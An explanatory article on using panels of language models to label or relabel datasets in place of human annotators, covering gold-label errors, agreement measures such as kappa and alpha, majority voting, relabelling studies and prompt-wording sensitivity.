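# Panels of language models as a substitute for human ground truth

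## What human ground truth is and how model raters stand in for it

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a system. Where the data are texts, those answers mostly come from people. Someone reads an item, which may be a sentence, a document or a chatbot's reply, and gives it a label: hateful or not hateful, relevant or irrelevant, joy or relief. Researchers need such labels by the thousand, people are slow and cost money, and since about 2023 many researchers have given the work to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model that labels items under written instructions is a *model rater*. Several raters that label the same items make up a *panel*. The common practice with a panel of models is to take the *majority vote*, the label most of them chose, and to carry on as if people had supplied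 it. (With three or more labels on offer, the winner may hold only a plurality.)

Whether that substitution is sound depends on how good the models are and on what the human labels were meant to capture. Dataset makers are often vague about the latter, and a panel can do well on one interpretation of a task and badly on another.

### How people make gold labels

An annotation project usually starts from a *codebook*, a document that defines each label and gives rules for difficult cases. Two or more annotators then label each item independently. They may be trained students, specialists such as radiologists, or crowd workers who take small paid tasks on a marketplace like Amazon Mechanical Turk. When their labels differ, the project either counts votes or adjudicates, which means that an expert decides the label or the annotators settle on one through discussion. The result is one *gold label*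 per item, and many later users of the dataset look only at that label.

Some gold labels are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked 160 items from each of four datasets that label whether one text is factually consistent with another. They had language models relabel the items, and two of the authors reviewed those where the models disagreed with the published label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. In one case, the source text introduced Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the gold label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent". The true error rates could be higher, because nobody rechecked the items where the models agreed with the original label.

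Other gold labels reflect decisions that later users have forgotten, rather than errors. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a mushroom dataset, a standard exercise for classifiers, that labels every mushroom edible or poisonous. The labels come from a field guide. The dataset groups mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, which is sensible, but it doesn't record which ones they were. If one of them is harmless, a rater that calls it edible is marked wrong.

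The rule for combining answers can also produce odd results. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 Reddit comments and asked raters which of 27 emotions the writer expressed, or whether the comment was neutral. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined when the first three had no label in common. Before training a classifier on the data, the researchers dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, followed one comment through this procedure: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One rater chose excitement and joy, another chose approval and relief, a third chose admiration, a fourth chose gratitude, and a fifth chose approval and desire. Approval became the gold label because it was the only one chosen twice, although three of the five raters had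 not chosen it. This comment is an extreme case, but weak agreement was common. At least two raters agreed on some label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

A *human reference* is the set of human labels that researchers compare a panel against. It means little unless they say who gave the labels and how the labels were combined.

### Three things a label can stand for

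Someone who gives the September comment to a panel of models may want to know what its writer felt, which is a fact about one person that they could in principle learn by asking that person. They may want the label that the GoEmotions definitions imply, whatever the writer felt. Or they may want to know how readers interpret the comment, in which case the answer is that two in five see approval and one in five see gratitude, which no single label can express. Accuracy is the share of a rater's labels that match the right answer, so its meaning depends on which of these is the target.

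When a question has a checkable answer, the facts determine who is right, and human labels are only evidence. Kucharski recalls Francis Galton's 1907 report on a livestock competition, in which several hundred guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198. The crowd could be accurate because the ox had a true weight and because the errors in the guesses largely cancelled. Voting relies on this cancellation, and nobody should take it for granted with models. On checkable questions, a panel can be more accurate than its human reference. Where the gold label is wrong, a correct answer from the panel counts as an error and lowers its measured accuracy.

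No independent measurement can settle whether a codebook label is correct. The right answer is whatever a careful reader would choose under the rules. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this kind of annotation prescriptive. Their example is a social media company that needs moderators to apply its content policy rather than their own feelings about each post. In a small experiment, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts, and measured agreement within each group on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The group asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" scored 0.20, and a group given detailed guidelines scored 0.78. The third group had to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but got only a short definition. It scored 0.15, so the higher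 agreement came from the detailed guidelines rather than from being asked to apply a rule.

Accuracy on such a task means following the codebook, so it is only as well defined as the codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) points out that when a model and a human coder differ, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow both readings. Comparing the model's label with one human label cannot show which of these is the case.

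Another possible target is the spread of opinion in a population. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts questions on which nearly everyone agrees (what is the capital of Italy?) with questions that divide even careful readers (is this comment toxic?). Plank calls the second kind of disagreement *human label variation*, which excludes slips of attention. If 56 of 100 readers choose one label and 44 another, and the majority label is treated as the single correct answer, a reader drawn at random has a 44% chance of being "wrong". A panel that always returns the majority label scores perfectly but doesn't reflect the other 44 readers' choice. It makes more sense to compare the panel's whole distribution of labels with the people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that, on tasks where several ratings may be correct, the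 usual validation methods picked a model judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for the ambiguity.

### ChaosNLI

In the data, annotators' carelessness looks just like real variation in their judgments. The ChaosNLI dataset deals with this problem unusually well, and much of the later evidence on panels relies on it. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced it in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets, 464,500 labels in all.

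In natural language inference, a reader gets a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Two of the source datasets, SNLI and MNLI, have this form. In the third, AlphaNLI, the reader gets the beginning and end of a short story and chooses which of two events is more likely to connect them.

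The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not identify bad workers by looking for those who disagreed with the others. Instead, they tested workers on separate, easy items on which more than 95% of 50 people had already agreed. Workers had to get five out of five right to start. After that, each new item had a one in ten chance of being another check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

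| Source of items | Items | Old gold label differs from the majority of 100 | A second 100 people reach the same majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaNLI | 1,532 | 10.64% | 97% |
| SNLI | 1,514 | 24.97% | 94% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 31.77% | 86% |

Some of the old majority labels did not hold when 100 new annotators judged each item. Three of the five original SNLI annotators had accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Other items have no majority label. For example, the new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

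Nie and colleagues deliberately chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so the table does not give an error rate for ordinary data. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI one. The last column, based on a sample of 200 items from each source, is more useful for judging panels. On the MNLI items, a second group of a hundred people reproduced the first group's majority only 86% of the time, so a panel of models that scored 86% there would be doing as well as another crowd. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) scores nine models against the majority of the hundred labels. That majority represents the most common opinion among readers, which is a very weak standard on items where the labels are almost evenly split.

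### Accuracy, F1, kappa and alpha

Plain accuracy flatters a rater when one label is rare. If 5 posts in 100 are hateful, a rater that answers "not hateful" every time is 95% accurate and has found nothing. Two further measures expose this. *Precision* is the share of the items a rater marked hateful that really are hateful according to the reference, and *recall* is the share of the truly hateful items that the rater marked. *F1* combines them:

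F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The classifier that Demszky and colleagues trained on GoEmotions, built on the language model BERT, had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83 on admiration, for an F1 of 0.65. On pride, its precision was higher (0.67) but its recall was much lower (0.25), for an F1 of 0.36. Its average F1 over all the labels was only 0.46, but Kucharski scored the human raters against the same gold labels and found that the classifier did better than 87% of them. It had learned the researchers' rule for combining the raters' answers, which no individual rater was trying to follow.

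These measures need a reference that one side treats as correct. Often there is none, only two raters of equal standing, and then the question is how far they agree beyond what luck would give them. *Cohen's kappa* answers it for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take 100 items and a yes-or-no question.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
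| **Rater A: yes** | 40 | 10 |
| **Rater A: no** | 10 | 40 |

The raters agree on 80 of 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each says yes half the time. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and both would say no on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If yes were rarer, with the same 20 disagreements but 5 items where both say yes and 75 where both say no, observed agreement would still be 0.8, but chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would fall to about 0.22. People often call values above 0.8 strong and values above 0.6 moderate, though these thresholds are conventions and opinions on them differ.

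*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how much the labels on the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how much they would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the items at random. Alpha works for any number of raters, even when some skip items, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Even with two raters and no missing labels, alpha differs from Cohen's kappa because it pools both raters' labels before calculating chance and corrects for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, calls the two equivalent in this case, which is not quite right. On the first table above, alpha is 0.602, close to kappa. But if one rater always says yes and the other always says no, kappa is 0 and alpha is nearly −1.

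Neither measure has anything to do with being correct. Two raters that make the same mistakes agree very well.

### From crowd workers to juries of models

Model raters came into wide use after Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave the same codebook to Mechanical Turk workers and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 6,183 tweets and news articles, the model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. The study measured accuracy as agreement with trained annotators, who were political science students. It counted only texts that both annotators had labeled the same way, so the comparison left out the hard texts. The model was also more consistent than it was accurate. With its randomness turned down, it gave the same label on two separate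 runs 97% of the time, averaged over the tasks, while pairs of trained annotators agreed 79% of the time. But when judging whether a tweet concerned content moderation, it was right for 70% of the older tweets and 59% of those from 2023.

Researchers then turned to panels, partly to reduce cost and partly because a single model tends to favour text from its own family. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, compared GPT-4 with a jury of three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The raters judged whether a model's answer to a question contained the reference answer. On one set of questions, the jury's agreement with human annotators reached a kappa of 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The jury also beat GPT-4 by smaller margins on two more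 sets, and it cost a seventh to an eighth as much. On one of those two sets, Haiku alone did slightly better than the jury. All these models are long out of date, and the task was close to one with checkable answers, so the result was never strong evidence that a jury could label hate speech or emotion the way people do.

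## How a panel of models labels or relabels a dataset

Labelling with a panel follows roughly the same steps as an ordinary annotation project, with models in place of human annotators. De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) set out these steps as a protocol in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, for researchers who have far more text than people could read. They tested it with eleven models on four datasets that already had human labels, so the panel's vote can be compared with those labels.

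### From codebook to labels

AI-CROWD is meant for tasks where exactly one label from a fixed list applies to each item. The researcher starts with a codebook, which should include typical and borderline examples of each label.

Tasks with overlapping labels need a separate answer for each label. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, labelled 97,696 election posts from X for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. A post could fit several categories or none, so they asked each model for a true-or-false answer on every category and collected five votes per post.

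The next step is to choose the models. De-Marcos and colleagues recommend 10 to 15, from different developers and of different sizes, in the hope that models with different training will make different mistakes. This range is a rule of thumb, and they did not test other panel sizes. Their own panel had three models from OpenAI, two each from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, and one each from xAI and DeepSeek. It included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. These models are well behind the best of December 2026.

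The codebook is then turned into a prompt containing the task, the labels with their definitions, the item, and an instruction to reply with a single label. In practice, the prompt can omit much of the codebook. The AI-CROWD prompt for news articles requests "the primary topic or theme" and lists four labels (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech) without definitions, so a model has to guess whether an article about a software company's profits belongs under Business or Sci/Tech. Only the prompt for SciCite, a dataset about why scientific papers cite each other, included definitions, and a second version without them produced less agreement. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well models follow a detailed codebook.

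Each model labels each item without seeing the others' answers. De-Marcos and colleagues advise setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. But in their own trial they left every setting except the reasoning level at its default, so a second run might give slightly different labels.

Researchers then have to check that each output is actually a label. De-Marcos and colleagues logged refusals and unreadable answers as errors, and repeated requests that had failed for reasons unrelated to the item, such as a usage limit. Wang and colleagues required the models to answer in a fixed structure and asked again when the structure was wrong.

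Mistakes in prompting models and reading their answers can be larger than any difference between the models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One prompt asked for answers in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the letter of the chosen option. Google's Gemma 4 copied the X itself on 404 of 500 questions, and the scoring script marked those answers wrong. On another benchmark, the maximum answer length was set too low for the server running GPT-5.4, so the server rejected all 2,189 requests. The script saved the error messages as answers, found an occasional A, B, C or D in them, and gave the model an accuracy of 0.3%. With a valid setting, the model scored 81.4%. A panel member that failed like this would cast meaningless votes, and the majority vote would usually hide the problem. It is safer to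 count unreadable outputs as abstentions and check every model's failure rate before counting votes.

### Votes, ties and disputed items

Before combining the models' votes, AI-CROWD users calculate Krippendorff's alpha across the models. If it is 0.6 or lower, they should revise the prompt or change the panel. If it is above 0.8, de-Marcos and colleagues consider agreement strong enough for the vote to stand in for ground truth. But alpha measures only agreement, so a value above 0.8 does not guarantee that the labels are correct, as the results below show.

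Each item gets the label with the most votes. Eleven models cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if all of them answer, but with three labels they can tie 5–5–1 or 4–4–3. De-Marcos and colleagues break ties alphabetically. On SciCite this rule always picks "background" over "method" and "method" over "result", but only 0.5% of items tied, so it hardly mattered. A panel with an even number of models could tie much more often, and the rule would then bias the whole dataset towards one label. Asking a person to settle the ties avoids this and takes little work when ties are few.

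When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, a panel may need a rule other than a majority vote. The industry consortium MLCommons runs a safety benchmark that sends 12,000 prompts to a chatbot and has a panel of models decide whether each reply breaks a safety policy. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, describes a panel made up of safety classifiers trained further for this benchmark and general-purpose models with tailored prompts. Three people labelled each reply in the training data, and the majority decided. To combine the panel's labels, MLCommons chose a rule that passes as few unsafe replies as possible, even though it marks many safe ones as unsafe. The paper identifies the panel's errors as the largest source of uncertainty the benchmark's developers had observed. Most of the benchmark's grades are based on comparing a chatbot with reference systems scored by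 the same panel, which cancels part of the bias. Outsiders can't check how much, because MLCommons keeps the models and the combining rule secret. A developer who knew them could use the panel as a filter and get a perfect score.

Whatever rule picks the final label, the dataset should also keep every model's label, because a file with only final labels doesn't distinguish a 6–5 vote from an 11–0 vote. AI-CROWD adds a column for the winning label's lead over the runner-up, which researchers can use to send the items with the closest votes to people.

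Checking disputed items finds errors, but measuring the accuracy of the whole dataset requires a random sample. Wang and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,000 randomly chosen posts, about 1% of the total, using the same definitions the models had received. Measured against the workers' labels, the models' recall ranged from 0.68 for satire to 0.90 for speculation. Recall doesn't count posts that the models marked and the workers did not.

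People can also take part from the start. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a procedure for historical documents, two sides label every entry, each consisting of a different pair of models backed by human reviewers. If the sides agree, the label is final; otherwise, an expert decides. The paper bounds the remaining error by multiplying the two sides' error rates, so two rates of 5% would leave at most 0.25%. This bound holds only if a mistake by one side doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

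### How close AI-CROWD came to the human labels

De-Marcos and colleagues drew 1,000 items from each dataset and compared the models' labels with the existing human ones. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last column is the plain average of the eleven models' scores.

| Dataset and task | Alpha | Majority vote | Best single model | Average model |
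|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: topic of a news article (4 labels) | 0.902 | 0.874 | 0.913 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.862 |
| IMDb: positive or negative film review (2) | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.961 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.936 |
| DBpedia-14: kind of thing described (14) | 0.928 | 0.985 | 0.987 (GPT-5.1) | 0.947 |
| SciCite: reason for a citation (3) | 0.681 | 0.791 | 0.819 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.746 |

The vote always beat the average model but never beat the best one. The paper's highlights present the vote more favorably, as "often rivaling or surpassing" the top models, and give its best score as 0.987, but in the results tables that score belongs to GPT-5.1. The vote does protect against picking the wrong model. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on AG News and SciCite but scored only 0.903 on IMDb and 0.888 on DBpedia-14, far below the vote on both. Researchers without human labels cannot know in advance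 whether a given model will do well on their task. Those with enough human labels to find the best model could have used it alone and done slightly better than the vote.

A vote sometimes beats all its members. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compares models with trained reviewers on two areas of content policy, using expert-adjudicated labels. The best single models did somewhat worse than a single reviewer. A vote of three models closed most of the gap, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 F1 points below the reviewer in the two areas. A vote of three reviewers beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points.

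The AI-CROWD results also show that a high alpha does not guarantee that the panel's vote will match the human labels. AG News and DBpedia-14 had nearly the same alpha, well above the 0.8 threshold, but the vote differed from the human label on about 126 of the 1,000 news articles and about 15 of the DBpedia entries. Some of those human labels may be wrong, but a reader could not tell from alpha that AG News needed much more checking than DBpedia-14.

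One step of the protocol is mistaken because it is circular. It scores each model by how often it matches the consensus label and treats the result as the model's skill, but each model's own vote helps to choose that label. A mistake that most of the panel makes therefore raises the score of every model that makes it. De-Marcos and colleagues write that this step "avoids circularity (since the consensus is derived from all models)", but deriving the consensus from all the models is what causes the circularity. On AG News, Grok 4.1 Fast matched the consensus most often, on 97.4% of items, but ranked sixth against the human labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked tenth of eleven against the consensus and first against the human labels. De-Marcos and colleagues suggest using these scores to drop models or weight their votes, which on AG News would have counted against the model that best matched the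 human labels.

### Relabelling data that already has labels

When a dataset already has labels, a panel can find the ones that may be wrong. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version of this method to clean 34 Chinese datasets. It kept each label that matched the majority answer of three commercial models and sent the rest to human annotators. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong label stays in the dataset whenever most of the models make the same mistake as the original annotator.

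Nahum and colleagues checked four factual-consistency datasets using averaged probabilities, a finer signal than a vote. They ran four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) on every item with four different prompts. Each of the sixteen runs gave a probability that the text was consistent with its source. If the average favoured "consistent", that became the ensemble's label, with the average as its confidence. For the mislabelled sentence about Hillary Clinton's nomination, the average probability of "consistent" was 0.98. The method flags an item when the ensemble's label differs from the published one and its confidence is above a chosen threshold.

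The two researchers reviewed the test items whose labels the ensemble contradicted, regardless of the ensemble's confidence. They saw the items in random order, without the published label or the ensemble's. Reviewers who can see a model's suggestion may lean towards it. The cases were not easy, as the two agreed on 75.7% of them at first and on 93.2% after discussing their differences.

| Dataset | Ensemble contradicts the published label | Published label is wrong |
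|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

With 160 items per dataset, these percentages mean that the ensemble contradicted 182 labels, of which 84 were wrong. Accepting the ensemble's label every time would have corrected those 84 but spoiled the other 98. When the ensemble's confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong, though a substantial minority were still right.

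The corrections changed the models' scores and rankings. Nahum and colleagues evaluated nine models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen consistent item above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that they had trained on items from the same datasets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80, moving from second place to eighth.

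The method itself causes part of this shift. A label could change only where the ensemble had contradicted it, so every correction moved the reference towards the ensemble's answers, and GPT-4 was one of the ensemble's four members. GPT-4o's score also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91, although it was not in this ensemble, so the improvement is probably real but likely overestimated.

Corrections made without a panel avoid that problem. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language in which software can test whether a conclusion follows. Two reviewers trained in logic found faulty formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO instances (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS instances. The FOLIO percentage overstates how common errors are, because some instances are stories of about six sentences and one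 error makes the whole instance count as faulty. The reviewers did not see the tested models' answers. Three models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points when measured against the corrected formulas. The models also received a corrected list of symbols to use, which may account for some of the gain.

### Replacing, flagging or dropping

When a label is doubtful, a team can replace it with the panel's answer, flag it for a person to review, or drop the item. For test data, the evidence favours flagging the label for review.

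The cybersecurity audit provides the clearest evidence against overwriting gold labels with the panel's answers. Berriche and colleagues flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same option and the gold label was a different one. They checked 998 flagged questions with GPT-5.4, which could search official vulnerability databases and similar sources. Some gold labels were plainly wrong. One gave the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes. But GPT-5.4 judged only 238 of the labels (23.8%) wrong and 653 (65.4%) right, with most of the rest uncertain. By that count, overwriting would have introduced nearly three errors for every one it removed. GPT-5.4 was one of the ten models in the study, so it was not a neutral checker, but two people who reviewed 50 of its decisions confirmed 46.

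On more subjective tasks, a disagreement between a model's label and the gold label may not point to an error. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) studies how to identify distorted habits of thinking in people's writing. The model's labels were more consistent than the human ones, and classifiers trained on them performed better. But when three psychology experts reviewed 101 items on which the model's label and the gold label differed, they split almost evenly between the two, and one expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases.

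Even a unanimous panel does not by itself justify overwriting a gold label. MMStar is a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, reused the answers of three small models and found 134 questions (8.9%) on which all readable answers agreed with each other but not with the gold label. On 17 of these, only two models had given a readable answer. Degtiarev and colleagues call the 134 questions candidates because nobody has reviewed them yet. They have good reason to be careful, because when two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. The count also depended heavily on the software, as an earlier version that copied gold labels into the models' answers found only 12 such questions.

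Overwriting labels has better support in training data, where a few wrong labels do less damage. Nahum and colleagues took training items on which the ensemble confidently contradicted the label, and either switched the label or removed the item. Both methods improved the resulting classifiers by up to 4% when the confidence threshold was high. Switching helped more, probably because it kept the training set at full size, but switching labels at random did not help. The researchers tested the classifiers on items with expert-checked labels, so they never used a model-made label as the final standard.

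Overwriting can also work on tasks with checkable answers if people review the doubtful cases. Brunello and colleagues had a single model, Gemma 4 31B, judge every formula in FOLIO and MALLS as correct, incorrect or unclear, and rewrite those it did not judge correct. They then simulated a perfect human reviewer who checked the unclear formulas first, then the rejected ones. The share of correct formulas reached 90% after this reviewer had checked about 20% of FOLIO, or 5% of MALLS. Without the model, a reviewer working in random order had to check 76% of either dataset to reach the same share. The MALLS result must come mostly from Gemma's rewriting, since repairing 5% of the formulas cannot raise accuracy from 58% to 90%. The procedure also introduced errors into up to 5% of 213 formulas from a third dataset that were known to be correct.

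Dropping a question makes sense when the question itself is broken, because no label would be right. Vendrow et al. (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave the questions in fifteen popular benchmarks to several of the strongest models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In the fourteen text benchmarks, they corrected the answers to 26 questions and dropped 310. One of the dropped questions mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. A panel asked to relabel it would still return a majority answer. The models' answers determined which questions were inspected, but people decided what to do with each one. The method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the official answer.

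Letting the panel decide what to drop is riskier, because the items it disputes include difficult ones with correct labels. After Gemma reviewed FOLIO and MALLS, more than 97% of the formulas it accepted were correct. But these made up only about half of the data, and Brunello and colleagues warn that keeping only them may discard the most challenging examples.

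## Prompt wording, formatting and punctuation

Two researchers using the same codebook and models will write different prompts, and some of their labels will differ as a result. A common remedy is to run several versions of the prompt and count each answer as a vote, as Nahum and colleagues did with four prompts per model. This removes only some of the errors that come from wording.

### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

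Suppose a model labels 100 posts as hateful or not hateful under five versions of a prompt, and each version gets 80 right. How much a vote over the five versions improves accuracy depends on whether they mislabel the same posts.

If the wording acts only as noise, every post has a 20% chance of a wrong label under each version, regardless of what happens under the others. The majority is then wrong only when at least three of the five versions are wrong on the same post. The probability of that is

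10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

so the vote gets about 94 posts right.

Suppose all five versions define hate as an attack on someone's race or religion, but the codebook also covers disability, and 20 of the posts attack disabled people. Every version mislabels those 20 posts, so the vote is unanimous but wrong on them and gets only 80 posts right. Fifty versions with the same definition would give the same result.

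Most sets of prompts produce a mixture. If 10 of each version's errors fall on the same posts every time and the other 10 scatter over the remaining 90 posts, the vote is wrong on about 11. It removes nearly all of the scattered errors and none of the repeated ones. (Real errors are rarely independent, so voting usually gains less than this arithmetic suggests.)

Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana (2026), in *When LLMs Annotate*, had six models label 750 Farsi sentence pairs for natural language inference under eight prompts. The prompts differed in instruction language, length and the order of the two sentences. Every model was most accurate when the context came before the statement, and many labels changed from one prompt to another. But each model also gave some items the same wrong label under all eight prompts, so no vote over those prompts could correct them. Many of the items with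 unstable labels were ambiguous or had doubtful gold labels, so it is worth recording which labels change before combining them by vote.

### How far wording and formatting move the results

Prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question, and the character that separates them can greatly change a model's score. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, such as a line break, a comma and a hash sign, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it was 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?".

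These gaps are between the best and worst separators. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so most of them did far less harm than the question mark. An easy fix is to tell the model in the prompt which character separates the examples, which raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points. Prompts without examples, like those in the AI-CROWD trial, don't have this problem.

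Much of the reported sensitivity may come from prompts that barely state the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts per dataset with ten that gave a clear instruction and listed the possible labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts but by 2–3% across the clear ones. A model that receives a film review and no instruction may continue the review. Researchers can still compare the probabilities it assigns to the two label words as the next word, but if both are tiny, the comparison is nearly arbitrary.

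Clear instructions did not always improve scores. On the AG News articles, every model scored lower with them than with minimal prompts. Adding two solved examples per label helped most consistently. The experiment used only small models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and some were base versions not trained to follow instructions. Underspecification may also explain part of the separator result, since telling the model what the separator is makes the prompt more specific.

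In the AI-CROWD trial, de-Marcos and colleagues ran their panel of eleven models on the SciCite citations twice, once with a prompt that defined the three labels and once with a prompt that only named them.

| SciCite, 1,000 items | Labels defined | Labels only named |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha across models | 0.681 | 0.568 |
| Average model (macro-F1) | 0.746 | 0.686 |
| Majority vote (macro-F1) | 0.791 | 0.757 |
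| Best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (macro-F1) | 0.819 | 0.767 |

Without definitions, the average model lost 0.060 and the vote lost 0.034. Voting therefore offset a little under half of the loss, the part that came from models making errors on different items. Nine of the eleven models did worse, while Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek did very slightly better. The missing definitions may not explain the whole drop, because the shorter prompt also adds a rule about what to do when several citations appear together.

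Labelled examples can help more than a long manual when some labels are rare. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, tested 48 models on nine tasks, though few models did all nine. One task was to tag parts of speech in eighteenth-century letters, using 139 tags. The researchers tried putting the full tagging manual in the prompt, and then a set of letters that people had already tagged. Accuracy was about the same, but macro-F1, which gives rare tags the same weight as common ones, was about 10% higher with the tagged letters.

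### Errors that better prompts leave in place

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) measures how often a better prompt corrects the mistakes a model made with the first one. The researchers, at the California Institute of Technology, ran nine models on 1,000 items from each of five datasets about toxic or hateful language. The first prompt only named the task. Later prompts added the dataset's definition, four labelled examples, or both, and some used examples that optimisation software had selected.

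The later prompts corrected 34.8% of the initial errors. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B, and was only 20.8% for wrong answers given with confidence above 90%. The later prompts also made some correct labels wrong, so adding the definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. A three-step conversation, which supplied examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, corrected just 18.7% of the errors.

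The 34.8% is an imperfect measure of what a good prompt can do. The paper's error counts imply eight later prompts per initial error, but only five types of prompt avoided mismatched definitions, so the figure may include prompts that used another dataset's definition. Faulty gold labels may also explain some of the uncorrected errors. Even so, rewording probably won't remove most of a model's mistakes.

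A separate experiment by Casanova and colleagues, using mismatched definitions, shows how a prompt can push a whole set of labels in one direction. What counts as toxic depends on the setting. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their plain-language summary, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may break the rules of an online game but isn't hate speech, because it targets no protected group. Giving the models narrow definitions of hate speech lowered the share of posts marked positive by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad definitions raised it by 9 to 13 points. If all the models on a panel receive the same unsuitable definition, their labels will tend to shift together, and a vote will preserve the shift.

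The choice of definition could affect accuracy more than the choice of model. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, while switching models changed accuracy by about 5% on average across the datasets. The models' stated confidence did not reflect the differences between definitions, averaging between 85% and 91% for every one.

A model that readily follows instructions will also follow bad ones. When given a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset, Mistral Small corrected 73.7% of its initial errors but made 21.0% of its correct labels wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out because 78% of its initial labels were correct.

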